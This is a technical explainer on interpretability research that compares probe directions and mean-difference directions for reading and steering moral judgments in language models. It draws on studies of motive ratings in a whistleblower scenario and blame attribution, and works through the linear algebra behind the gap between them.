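# Why directions that detect moral content in language models often fail to change their moral verdicts

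## What does it mean to read a moral judgment from a model, and to change it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It answers moral questions the same way. Given a description of an act and the question "Was this justified?", it assigns some probability to "Yes" and some to "No". Interpretability research studies what happens inside the model between the text and the answer. Researchers can try to read a moral judgment from the model's internal numbers before any answer appears, and they can alter those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Researchers who can read a moral judgment this way often still can't change it.

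### The numbers inside

At each token of the text, and after each of its layers, a model holds a long list of numbers called an activation. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the small open model that Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer ℓ as a sum over all the layers so far:

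h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 encodes the token itself, Attn_k is what layer k brings in from other positions in the text, and MLP_k is the output of a smaller network that works on each position separately. This running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so anything a researcher adds at layer 13 reaches layer 14 just as the model's own additions do.

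The running example here is a pair of phrases from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Five annotators confirmed that pairs like this one differ in a moral standard and agreed on which version is better. The two versions also have the same number of tokens, so their activations line up position by position. Suppose a researcher has a few hundred such pairs, follows every phrase with "Was this justified?", and records the activation at one layer, at the last token before the answer. The activations form two clouds of points in a space of several thousand dimensions, one for acceptable acts and one for unacceptable ones.

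### What counts as the verdict

Before it computes probabilities, the model gives each possible next token a raw score, the logit. The simplest measure of a verdict is the gap between two of them:

z = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

The gap equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a gap of 2 makes "Yes" about 7.4 times as probable as "No", and a negative gap means "No" is more probable. Liga and colleagues mostly use a broader score, the total probability of 14 approving words (such as "acceptable" and "justified") minus that of 14 disapproving ones.

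When the question asks for a rating, the usual measure is the expected rating. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) computes it on a six-point scale as R = Σ k·p_k, where p_k is the model's probability for the digit k, rescaled so that the six probabilities sum to one. A model split evenly between 4 and 5 gets 4.5, so the measure can show small shifts that don't change the most probable digit. The paper discards any rating for which the six digits together hold less than 20% of the probability before rescaling. This filter matters more when researchers modify activations, because the formula gives a number even if the model is about to produce gibberish.

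An intervention could also change the verdict on each text in a pair without changing the difference between the two verdicts. For example, it could raise the model's approval of comforting and of mocking by the same amount, which would preserve the moral distinction between them.

### Two directions from the same activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds everything up, and turns the total into a probability:

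p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise the cross-entropy over the labelled examples:

L = −(1/n) Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

where y_i is 1 for an acceptable act and 0 for an unacceptable one. The loss is small when the probe puts high probability on the correct label and grows without limit when it is confidently wrong. Nothing else enters. In particular, the model's own answer to "Was this justified?" appears nowhere in the formula.

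The probe direction is the weight vector w, treated as a direction in activation space. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) is a typical example of this practice. It trains one linear probe for each of six "moral foundations" (care/harm, fairness/cheating and so on) at each of 16 layers, and scales every weight vector to length one. Those probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so they detect a topic. The probe in the running example has to distinguish good conduct from bad, which sounds harder.

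A common score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random acceptable example above a random unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A poor score does not prove that the model lacks the information, because a linear probe can only find what lies along a line, and Barez and colleagues list several cases in which models store information in nonlinear form.

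The other direction needs no fitting at all. Average the activations of the acceptable texts, average those of the unacceptable texts, and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the mean-difference direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call it the mass-mean direction. It is the "difference-in-means" vector of *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), and the method known as contrastive activation addition uses the same vector. That method starts from pairs and averages their differences, which sounds like a different recipe but comes to the same thing:

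(1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) = (1/N) Σ h_i⁺ − (1/N) Σ h_i⁻ = μ₊ − μ₋

Changing which mocking example is paired with which comforting example changes the individual differences but not their average. It also affects how tightly the differences cluster around that average, which Braun measures separately. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, of all single vectors v, the mean difference minimises the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², the squared distance between a shifted "unacceptable" activation and its "acceptable" partner. The theorem doesn't establish what answer the model will give after the shift.

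Some researchers instead take the first principal component of the paired differences, the direction along which they vary most. It need not resemble the mean difference. Suppose activations had only two numbers and two pairs gave the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). The mean difference is (1, 0), because the first number shifts by 1 in both pairs and the shifts in the second cancel. Only the second number varies, so the principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean difference. Im and Li point out that in the extreme case where every pair differs by the same vector, the mean recovers that vector, but the principal component is undefined because the differences have no variance. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the steering software described in *EasySteer* (2025) compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and flips the vector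 if it points the wrong way.

So one set of labelled activations yields at least two candidate "acceptability" directions, w and d. They can differ considerably, because the spread of points within each cloud affects w but not d.

### Pushing, removing, swapping

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The later layers then compute from h′, and the researcher measures the verdict again. Wu and Shi steered a model's ratings of a whistleblower's motives this way. Their v was the difference between the average activations of texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite. This gives α a natural unit, because α = 1 moves the average of one class to the average of the other. A probe's weight vector has no such unit, so comparing w and d means little until both are on a common scale. One option is to give them equal length.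 Marks and Tegmark, who studied true and false statements, instead scale each direction so that adding it to the average activation of false statements gives the same probe score as the average activation of true ones.

An intervention may also disturb the output because of its size, whatever its direction, so a large change in the output is not necessarily meaningful. The random-direction control tests for this by repeating the intervention along a randomly chosen direction. When Wu and Shi tried random vectors of the same length as their motive vectors, the output became incoherent, whereas the motive vectors shifted the ratings gradually.

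Ablation takes a component out. For a direction v of length one,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The product v·h is how far the activation h extends along v. Subtracting that much of v gives a new activation h′ with v·h′ = 0 and doesn't change anything perpendicular to v. If the verdict relied on the component along v, the verdicts on comforting and mocking should become more similar.

Interchange, also called activation patching, replaces part of the activation on one input with the same part from another. For example, we can run the model on "mocking" but replace the activation's component along v with the one that "comforting" produced. If v has length one, the formula is h′ = h_mock + (v·h_comfort − v·h_mock)v, so the new component along v is always a value that a real text produced.

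### Decodable, able to move the output, used

The usual reason to expect a direction that detects a concept to also change a model's behaviour is the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, where projecting onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present and adding the direction changes behaviour to match. They treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. The hypothesis also combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a probe can decode the information, that a direction can change the output, and, most strongly, that the model uses the information, so that its answers on everyday inputs depend on it.

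Decodable information may have no grip on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this for grammar in BERT, an earlier language model. From the activations just before BERT's word-prediction step, a linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the commoner label. They then trained probe after probe and projected out each one's direction until no linear classifier did appreciably better than guessing. Word prediction went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Doing the same for coarse parts of speech, which a probe could read with 92% accuracy, cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%, far below the 89.7% that remained after removing equally many random directions. High probe accuracy went with both outcomes. The authors suspect that BERT has finished with phrase boundaries by that stage, which is a reminder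 that the result holds for one place in the network. (With the target word hidden from the model, removing phrase starts did cost a little, about 0.8 of a percentage point.)

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for comforting and −1 for mocking, but no later layer uses it. Changing this number by any amount has no effect on the verdict, even though a probe on it tells the two texts apart perfectly. The second number is 0 for both texts, and the verdict depends on it.

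The same toy example shows that changing the output by intervening on a direction does not prove that the model ordinarily uses that direction. An interchange from comforting, (1, 0), into mocking, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). The verdict on mocking rises because the second number is now 1, a value that neither text ever produces. Copying the whole activation across would have given (1, 0) and left the verdict unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) worked out this mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it a dormant pathway. The diagonal correlates with the concept through the first number and affects the output through the second. They found a real case in a task where a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. A single direction seemed to carry the needed information, in a layer that earlier work had found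 to contribute almost nothing.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes the dispute and offers a more general account. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction. In one small model judging film reviews, a direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as copying the entire final activation did. An effect that large reflects what the direction was trained to do at least as much as what the network does without intervention.

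A direction can also change a model's answers without being a good detector of what those answers are about. Marks and Tegmark computed a direction as the difference between mean activations on non-factual text ending in a probable word and on non-factual text ending in an improbable one. This direction classified truth worse than chance on some datasets. Yet adding it to the activations of false statements moved one model's answers about 70% of the way from false to true. This may have worked because truth and probability nearly coincided in the test statements.

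Showing that a model ordinarily uses a piece of information takes more than one test. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), which reruns the BERT experiments with similar overall results, lists four steps: show that the information is present, that removing it lowers performance, that removing random information lowers performance less, and that putting the information back restores performance.

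A probe separates the activations for the comforting texts from those for the mocking texts almost without error, yet pushing along its direction may barely shift the gap between "Yes" and "No". Pushing along the difference between the two groups' averages often shifts it much more, even though the linear representation hypothesis would make the probe's direction the obvious choice. Both vectors come from the same activations and labels at the same layer, so the explanation must lie in how the two calculations treat those activations or in what the later layers do with the result.

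## Where has a moral probe read a model well but failed to change its answer?

The clearest case comes from Wu and Shi's study of malice. People who read about a physician reporting a colleague's fraud attribute some ill will to the physician, while language models attribute almost none. A model might hold information that points to malice but leave it out of its answer, perhaps because its training discouraged such remarks, or it might lack that information. To find out which, Wu and Shi trained probes on the model's activations. When they pushed the activations along one of the probe directions, the model's rating barely changed.

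### A whistleblower and four motives

Human participants had already rated the scenario in an earlier psychology experiment. In it, Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for services that nobody provided, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer either tells no one or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model reads one version in the role of a survey respondent of a given age and gender, then rates from 1 to 6 how much it agrees with one statement about Dr Bauer. The twelve statements cover four motives: duty (he wanted "to do the right thing"), concern for others ("help others"), self-interest ("gain an advantage") and intent to harm ("humiliate others").

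Wu and Shi ran most of their tests on Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 48 layers. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did. It rated his intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower in all four versions. Nine other models, including four of Anthropic's Claude models, gave similarly charitable ratings, but outsiders can see only the Claude models' answers.

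### Training a probe for malice

The training texts describe 70 everyday events unrelated to medical billing. In one, Tom tells his landlord that an upstairs tenant keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Four versions of the story differ only in the sentence that gives Tom's motive. He believes in respecting rules, worries about the dog, hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. Because the same action appears with every motive, it does not predict the label.

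For the intent to harm, Wu and Shi added two more versions of each event, bringing the total to 420 texts. One denies the malicious motive in nearly the same words, and the other denies a kind motive before stating the malicious one. A probe that only detected words like "trouble" would misclassify the denials. Three volunteers judged the motive in each of the original 280 texts, and 98% of their judgments matched the intended label.

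The researchers put every text into the same survey prompt as the whistleblower scenario. They recorded the activation after every third layer at the prompt's last token, just before the model produces a digit, and fitted one logistic regression per motive and layer. They took the model's expected rating at the same token in the same run. To compare the regressions' outputs with the ratings, they rescaled both so that 0 is the average for training texts that state an opposing motive and 1 is the average for those that state the motive itself.

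A layer counted only if its probe passed these checks. The probe's AUROC on events left out of training had to be at least 0.8. Adding an irrelevant sentence ("Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon") had to change its reading by less than 0.2. A probe for intent to harm also had to read below 0.5 on a sentence denying the motive.

An AUROC of 0.8 is a modest threshold, and the scenario provides better evidence that the probe worked. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When they only gave him a reason for a grudge, the reading rose by 0.24 and the model's rating by 0.20. The self-interest probe did less well. A sentence about a rivalry for a position raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03.

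The researchers found no sign of hidden suspicion with these probes. When Dr Bauer went to the authorities, the reading for intent to harm was 0.16 and the rating was 0.01, a difference well within the margin of error. When he went to the newspaper, both rose, to 0.53 and 0.46. For the kind motives, however, the ratings were well above the readings. When he went to the authorities, duty had a reading of 0.66 and a rating of 1.26, and concern for others had a reading of 0.08 and a rating of 0.75.

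For the intent to harm, the probe's reading and the model's rating rose and fell together, both across versions of the story and when the story included a grudge. We would expect this if the model computed its rating from whatever the probe direction measures.

### Five times the distance, almost no effect

Before pushing along the probe direction, Wu and Shi had to convert it. They had fitted the probe to standardised activations, in which each number has its average subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation:

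s = Σ w_i (h_i − m_i)/σ_i + b

Here m_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the i-th number over the training activations. An intervention changes the raw number h_i, whose coefficient in this formula is w_i/σ_i. The probe direction in raw units is therefore the vector of values w_i/σ_i, scaled to length one.

Dividing by σ_i shifts the direction toward numbers that vary little. Suppose an activation has two numbers with equal weights of 1 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The raw weights are then 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the second number. Moving one unit along it shifts the second number by ten of its standard deviations and the first by about a thousandth of a standard deviation. The probe for intent to harm also concentrated on numbers that vary little, for reasons given in the next section.

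The researchers measured each push against the distance between two class averages, one for texts stating an intent to harm and one for texts stating concern for others. At layer 30, these averages are 20.6 units apart in a straight line but only 0.07 units apart along the probe direction. The ratio of these distances, about 0.003, is the cosine of the angle between the probe direction and the line joining the averages, so the angle is 89.8 degrees. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02 in size, so the probe direction was closer to perpendicular to that line than a random direction would usually be.

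Wu and Shi pushed along the probe direction by multiples of the 0.07 units, not of the 20.6. Pushes of up to five times the 0.07 units moved the rating by at most 7% of the gap between its two anchors. That gap was roughly 2.3 to 2.7 rating points in the later main run, so the effect was less than a fifth of a point on the six-point scale. At ten times the 0.07 units in the malicious direction, and at twenty times in either direction, the model stopped answering with a digit.

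A push of 0.07 units along the probe direction raises the probe's score as much as a push of 20.6 units along the difference between the class means. Write r for the raw weights w_i/σ_i, and μ_H and μ_P for the average activations of the harm texts and the concern texts. Moving an activation by the full mean difference changes the score by r·(μ_H − μ_P). Moving it 0.07 units along the probe direction changes the score by ‖r‖ × 0.07, which is the same amount because 0.07 is the component of μ_H − μ_P along r. Pushing five times as far raised the score by five times the gap between the average harm text and the average concern text, but the model's rating hardly changed.

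The pushes failed to change the rating partly because they were tiny. Five times 0.07 is 0.35 units, less than 2% of the length of the mean difference, and a push that short would probably do little along most directions. But longer pushes weren't usable, because 0.7 units was already enough to ruin the output. Later layers evidently do respond to the quiet numbers that dominate the probe direction, but not by raising or lowering the rating. Wu and Shi scaled their random directions to the full 20.6 units, so we can't tell whether a random push of 0.7 units would also ruin the output.

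### The same layer, the difference between the averages

In the same exploratory run, pushing the model along the mean difference between the harm texts and the concern texts gradually changed its rating of intent to harm. Random pushes of equal length made the output incoherent and left only 3 to 5% of the model's probability on the six digits. A stricter control used another meaningful direction, the duty average minus the self-interest average, after removing its overlap with the harm direction. A push of equal length along this direction changed the rating of concern for others but barely changed the rating of intent to harm.

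Both pushes act on the last token, so the probe direction's failure can't be blamed on a layer or position that no longer affects the answer. But the two directions come from different contrasts. The mean difference compares harm texts with concern texts, while the probe had to separate harm texts from everything else, including denials that use most of the same words. Some of the gap between the two directions may therefore come from the choice of labels rather than from the difference between fitting and averaging.

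In a second, larger experiment, Wu and Shi tested whether steering could bring the model's ratings to the human level. They steered at layer 33 using only mean differences, with all twelve statements and 50 simulated respondents for each version of the story. They pushed each unkind motive up and each kind one down.

| Motive and direction of push | Length of the full shift (α = 1) | Model minus human rating before | α that came closest to the human rating | Model minus human rating at that α |
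|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty, down | 34.6 | +0.37 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Concern for others, down | 40.4 | +0.53 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Self-interest, up | 44.9 | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Intent to harm, up | 44.7 | −0.70 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The values in the last column are near zero partly because the researchers searched for the strength that closed each gap. But such a strength existed for every motive, and the model kept all its probability on the digits throughout. Three of the ratings moved smoothly, but the rating of duty hardly changed up to α = 0.8, where it was still 0.26 above the human level, and then dropped to 0.80 below it at α = 1.

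Each shift also changed the ratings of motives other than the one it was named after. Wu and Shi describe the shifts as acting by valence, meaning whether a motive is kind or unkind. At the strength that corrected the intent to harm, the gap for self-interest also shrank, from −0.89 to −0.06, and at the strength that corrected self-interest, the gap for intent to harm shrank from −0.70 to −0.05. But valence does not explain all the changes. Both shifts also raised the rating of concern for others, which was already too high, from 0.53 above the human level to 0.78 and 1.15, although a less charitable view of Dr Bauer should have lowered it. Shifting duty or concern down lowered the unkind ratings as well as the kind ones. Part of what changed may be how high a number the model gives to any statement about him.

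The size of the shift may matter here too. At layer 30, the push towards harm had little effect on other statements up to α = 1, but at α = 2, a push of 41 units, it affected them as well. The shift that corrected the intent to harm at layer 33 was nearly as long, at 39 units. Matching an average also didn't reproduce how human ratings vary between versions of the story, except roughly for the intent to harm.

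These results are limited evidence about moral judgment. The probe direction that failed was for one motive in one model, and Wu and Shi tested it on 20 simulated respondents per version of the story, in an analysis they had preregistered as exploratory. Rating a motive also differs from judging whether an act was right or wrong. Someone can believe that Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate Dr Schmitt and still think he was right to report the fraud. Models' answers show the same separation. In an earlier study that Wu and Shi describe, five models ranked the physician's moral character across the versions as people did, but attributed kinder motives to him.

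### A study where probe directions did change blame

Judgments of blame are closer to moral verdicts, and the only study of them to steer along probe weights with proper controls got the opposite result. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much responsibility or blame a person in a story deserved, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the options. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings without knowing that cleaners are inside one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building anyway, and the soldier who carries out the order also knows.

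Psychologists have long held that such judgments depend on a few features of the case. Yu and colleagues labelled each question for five of them: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. They fitted a logistic probe for each feature in five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe's input was the activation from which the model predicts its answer word, after it has written out its reasoning. For made-up stories, the researchers tested each probe on a type of scenario left out of its training. In the three largest models, the probes for intention and duty reached nearly 90% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

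To steer the model, they took a probe's weight vector, removed what it shared with the weight vectors of the other features, and scaled the rest to length one. They added or subtracted eight units of this vector at the position where the model chooses its answer. Since every story ends badly, more intention or more duty should mean more blame. A question the model had originally answered "medium" counted as a success only if adding the vector raised the answer and subtracting it lowered the answer. An original answer of "no" only had to rise and one of "high" only had to fall, and an unchanged answer counted as a failure. The researchers required success on significantly more than half of the questions, in comparison with the untouched model and with each of two control directions.

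One control was a random direction of the same length. The other came from a probe they fitted in the same way after shuffling the labels. The second control is more informative because a shuffled-label probe can concentrate on quiet numbers just as easily, and differs only in having no connection to the concept.

Intention and duty passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the network. Across all five features, 33 of 50 combinations of model, feature and question type passed at 60% depth. The weakest feature was whether the person could have prevented the outcome, which passed only in isolated cases.

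A direction taken from logistic probe weights can therefore change a moral judgment, and a later section describes another moral experiment in which such a direction steered best. Yu and colleagues' procedure differed from Wu and Shi's in several ways that could matter. Yu and colleagues fitted their probes to raw activations, without dividing by standard deviations. Their pushes were eight units long, whereas the longest push that left Gemma's rating intact and nearly unmoved was 0.35 units, although units in different models aren't directly comparable. They also had thousands of labelled questions. Comparing the two studies doesn't show which of these differences was responsible. Yu and colleagues also didn't steer with mean differences, so it's unknown whether that would have worked even better on their questions.

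Two features of the design make the positive result weaker than it looks. First, the researchers took the most probable of the four permitted answer words, so a model that was about to produce nonsense would still have registered an answer. Wu and Shi's check on how much probability remained on the digits would have caught such a breakdown. The control directions help, but a concept direction and a random direction may not damage the output equally. Second, the smallest Llama model in the steering tests, Llama-3.2-1B, gave blame levels that matched the human labels only about one time in six or seven across different prompts, and its ranking of the people in a story was close to random. Steering that shifts this model's answers therefore changes which word it chooses, but perhaps does little to change a moral judgment.

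In the same study, steering often failed at positions where probes read the features well. At the final layer, the features remained readable, but only 9 of the 50 combinations passed. Yu and colleagues also moved both the probe and the steering to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The probes' average balanced accuracy was slightly higher there, at 73.8% against 71.1%, but the steering effects became patchy and depended on the model, feature and layer. The features that were easiest to read were also the easiest to steer with, but this pattern did not hold for positions in the network.

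The weak results at the final layer may be partly due to using a push of fixed length. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the typical size of the numbers in an activation grows about eightfold from the early to the late layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. If the five steered models behave similarly, a push of eight units is large relative to the activations in early layers and much smaller relative to those at the end. The fixed length can't be the whole explanation, because only 6 of the 50 combinations passed at 20% depth, where the same push would be relatively large.

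### Perfect accuracy without a controlled test

The highest accuracies for moral probes come from work that has barely tested whether the directions affect the model's behavior. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, by the same author, all six moral-foundation probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer of OLMo-2 1B. That figure is less impressive because each probe had only 32 training pairs, the accuracy is the best of 16 layers, and the test sets were so small that even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

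Many of these pairs are also easy to separate by vocabulary. A typical pair is "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson found that a classifier that only counts words got 86% on the pairs. Harder pairs keep the action the same and change a detail that looks harmless on its own, such as whether the last loaf of bread goes to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. On those, the word-count classifier got 63% and a probe on the final OLMo-2 1B model got 86%. A probe trained on three kinds of hard pair and tested on a fourth still got 85%, compared with 60% for word counts. So the activations carry moral information beyond single words. But a score near 100% on the easier pairs may be due in large part to vocabulary, and it gives little reason to expect that the probe has found anything the model's verdict depends on.

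The probe directions in this work also differ considerably from the one that failed in Gemma. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compares each probe direction with the mean-difference direction for the same foundation and finds cosines of 0.67 to 0.72, or angles of roughly 44 to 48 degrees. A push along one of these probe directions is therefore largely a push along the mean difference too. Training a moral probe evidently does not always produce the near-right angle that Wu and Shi found.

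The paper compares the two directions' angles but not their effects on moral answers. It does report causal checks on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which the author calls preliminary evidence. Removing a foundation's direction disturbed the model's continuations of texts about that foundation more than its continuations of other texts, and adding the direction shifted the continuations further as its strength increased. But the paper uses "foundation directions" for both probe weights and mean differences and doesn't specify which it tested, so the results aren't clear evidence for or against either. The checks had no random-direction control, and the largest effects came at a strength of 20, which the author describes as outside the model's normal range of activations. The checks also measured the text the model wrote, not its judgments of anyone's conduct.

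Reblitz-Richardson also reports that in a related model, OLMo-3 7B, the layers where a probe could best read moral information were not the layers where interventions affected the output most. If this held up, researchers who chose a layer by probe accuracy would tend to intervene at the wrong layer, whichever direction they used. But the layer with the best probe changed when the probes were retrained from a different random starting point, and the analysis had no control to show that the effects were specific to moral information. Reblitz-Richardson offers the observation only as a lead for future work.

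## Why does the best classifier point away from the difference between the averages?

A direction separates two classes well if their averages lie far apart along it compared with how widely each class spreads out. The mean difference depends only on the averages, while the direction a classifier finds also depends on the spread. The two directions can therefore be almost at right angles, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

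### Dividing the gap by the spread

Write Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋ for the mean difference. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, the matrix that records how the numbers in an activation vary, alone and together, among examples with the same label. Assume both classes share it. The separation along a direction v is then

D(v) = (v·Δμ) / √(vᵀΣv)

The top is the distance between the two averages along v, and the bottom is the standard deviation of each class along v. Among vectors of length one, the mean-difference direction makes the top as large as possible. To maximise the whole fraction, substitute u = Σ^½v:

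D = u·(Σ^−½Δμ) / ‖u‖

This is largest when u is parallel to Σ^−½Δμ, which gives v = Σ^−½u and therefore

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Statisticians call this direction Fisher's linear discriminant. Marks and Tegmark point out that multiplying every activation by Σ^−½ gives the classes the same spread in all directions, and that the best classifier in these rescaled coordinates is the difference between the averages. The classifier therefore differs from the mean difference only in measuring the gap between the classes in units of spread instead of raw activation units.

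Logistic regression arrives at the same place. If both classes have a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at h is

½(h − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₋) − ½(h − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₊) = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant

because the two hᵀΣ⁻¹h terms cancel. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds have exactly this linear form, so with enough data its weights converge to Σ⁻¹Δμ. Marks and Tegmark include a proof. (Real probes learn from a few hundred examples, which adds errors that the next section takes up.) Under the same assumptions no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note.

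The classifier and the mean difference point the same way if each class spreads equally in all directions, or if Δμ lies along one of the principal axes of the spread. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes that they stay close as long as the spread isn't too uneven. A standard inequality puts the cosine between the two directions at no less than 2√κ/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. That minimum is 0.8 for κ = 4 but only 0.02 for κ = 10,000. For the cosine to be as low as the 0.003 that Wu and Shi found in Gemma, the standard deviation along the direction of largest variance would have to be roughly 600 times that along the direction of smallest variance. This is only a rough guide to their case, since they fitted their probe to 420 texts and a slightly different contrast.

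### A loud number and a quiet one

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently within each class. The loud number is 2 higher on average for acceptable acts such as comforting a child than for unacceptable ones such as mocking a child, and its standard deviation within each class is also 2. The quiet number is only 0.1 higher on average, but its standard deviation is 0.02. Then

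Δμ = (2, 0.1) and w = (2/2², 0.1/0.02²) = (0.5, 250)

The classifier gives the quiet number 500 times the weight of the loud one. The cosine between its weight vector and Δμ is about 0.05, which is an angle of 87 degrees.

The classifier direction w is a far better detector than Δμ, the difference between the averages. For normal distributions, the AUROC along a direction is Φ(D/√2), where D is the separation along that direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The separation is about 1 along Δμ, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76, and 5.1 along w, which gives 0.9998.

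Suppose the rest of the model uses only the loud number. A push of length one along the classifier direction moves that number by 0.002, while the same push along Δμ moves it by 0.999. The classifier direction would then be a nearly perfect probe but have almost no effect when used for steering, while Δμ would be a mediocre detector that steers well.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off using two quantities: how well a direction predicts the label (the squared correlation, R²) and the total variance of the activations along it. A least-squares classifier maximises R² alone, whereas the mean difference maximises R² multiplied by the variance. The quiet number here has an R² of 0.86 and a variance of 0.0029, giving a product of 0.0025, while the other number has an R² of 0.20 and a variance of 5, giving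 a product of 1.

### How an unrelated feature tilts the classifier

Uneven spread also arises when two features overlap. Marks and Tegmark imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. True and false statements vary equally in the unrelated feature, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, and the difference points exactly along the truth direction. But the unrelated feature still adds noise to any score read along the truth direction, because the two directions overlap. Logistic regression reduces this noise by tilting its direction away from the unrelated feature.

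To put numbers on it, let truth lie along (1, 0) and the unrelated feature along (1, 1)/√2. If the unrelated feature is by far the largest source of variation, the best classifier is close to (1, −1)/√2, which is perpendicular to it and 45 degrees from the truth direction. We can write that classifier direction as a mixture of the two features:

(1, −1)/√2 = √2·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1)/√2

A unit push along the classifier therefore adds 1.41 units of truth but also removes one unit of the unrelated feature. For a moral probe, the unrelated feature could be, for example, how emotional the wording is. Steering along the probe would then make the text look more acceptable and less emotional, or the reverse. A push along the mean difference would not change the wording feature.

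This holds only because the wording feature is unrelated to whether an act is acceptable. If the training texts described acceptable acts in calmer wording, the mean difference would also contain some of the wording feature.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings to tell two mental states apart, then took large weights to show which brain regions were involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why this interpretation can be badly wrong. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first,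 although it records none of the brain signal.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which is the set of weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which is how the signal shows up across the sensors. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). In this report, a linear probe is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern.

They also showed how to get from one to the other, by multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data. With the within-class covariance this is immediate, since ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ. It also works with the total covariance, which ignores the labels. If a share π of the examples is positive, the total covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying it by w gives

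[1 + π(1 − π)·ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ]·Δμ

The bracket is a single number, so the product still points along Δμ. In the loud-and-quiet example with equal classes, the bracket is 7.5 and Δμ is (2, 0.1), so the product is (15, 0.75).

One of their examples has class averages that differ by (3, 0) and a within-class covariance with rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The best filter is proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the second number, whose average is the same in both classes, because that number helps cancel noise in the first. Multiplying (1, 2) by the covariance gives (0.42, 0), which points in the same direction as the difference between the averages.

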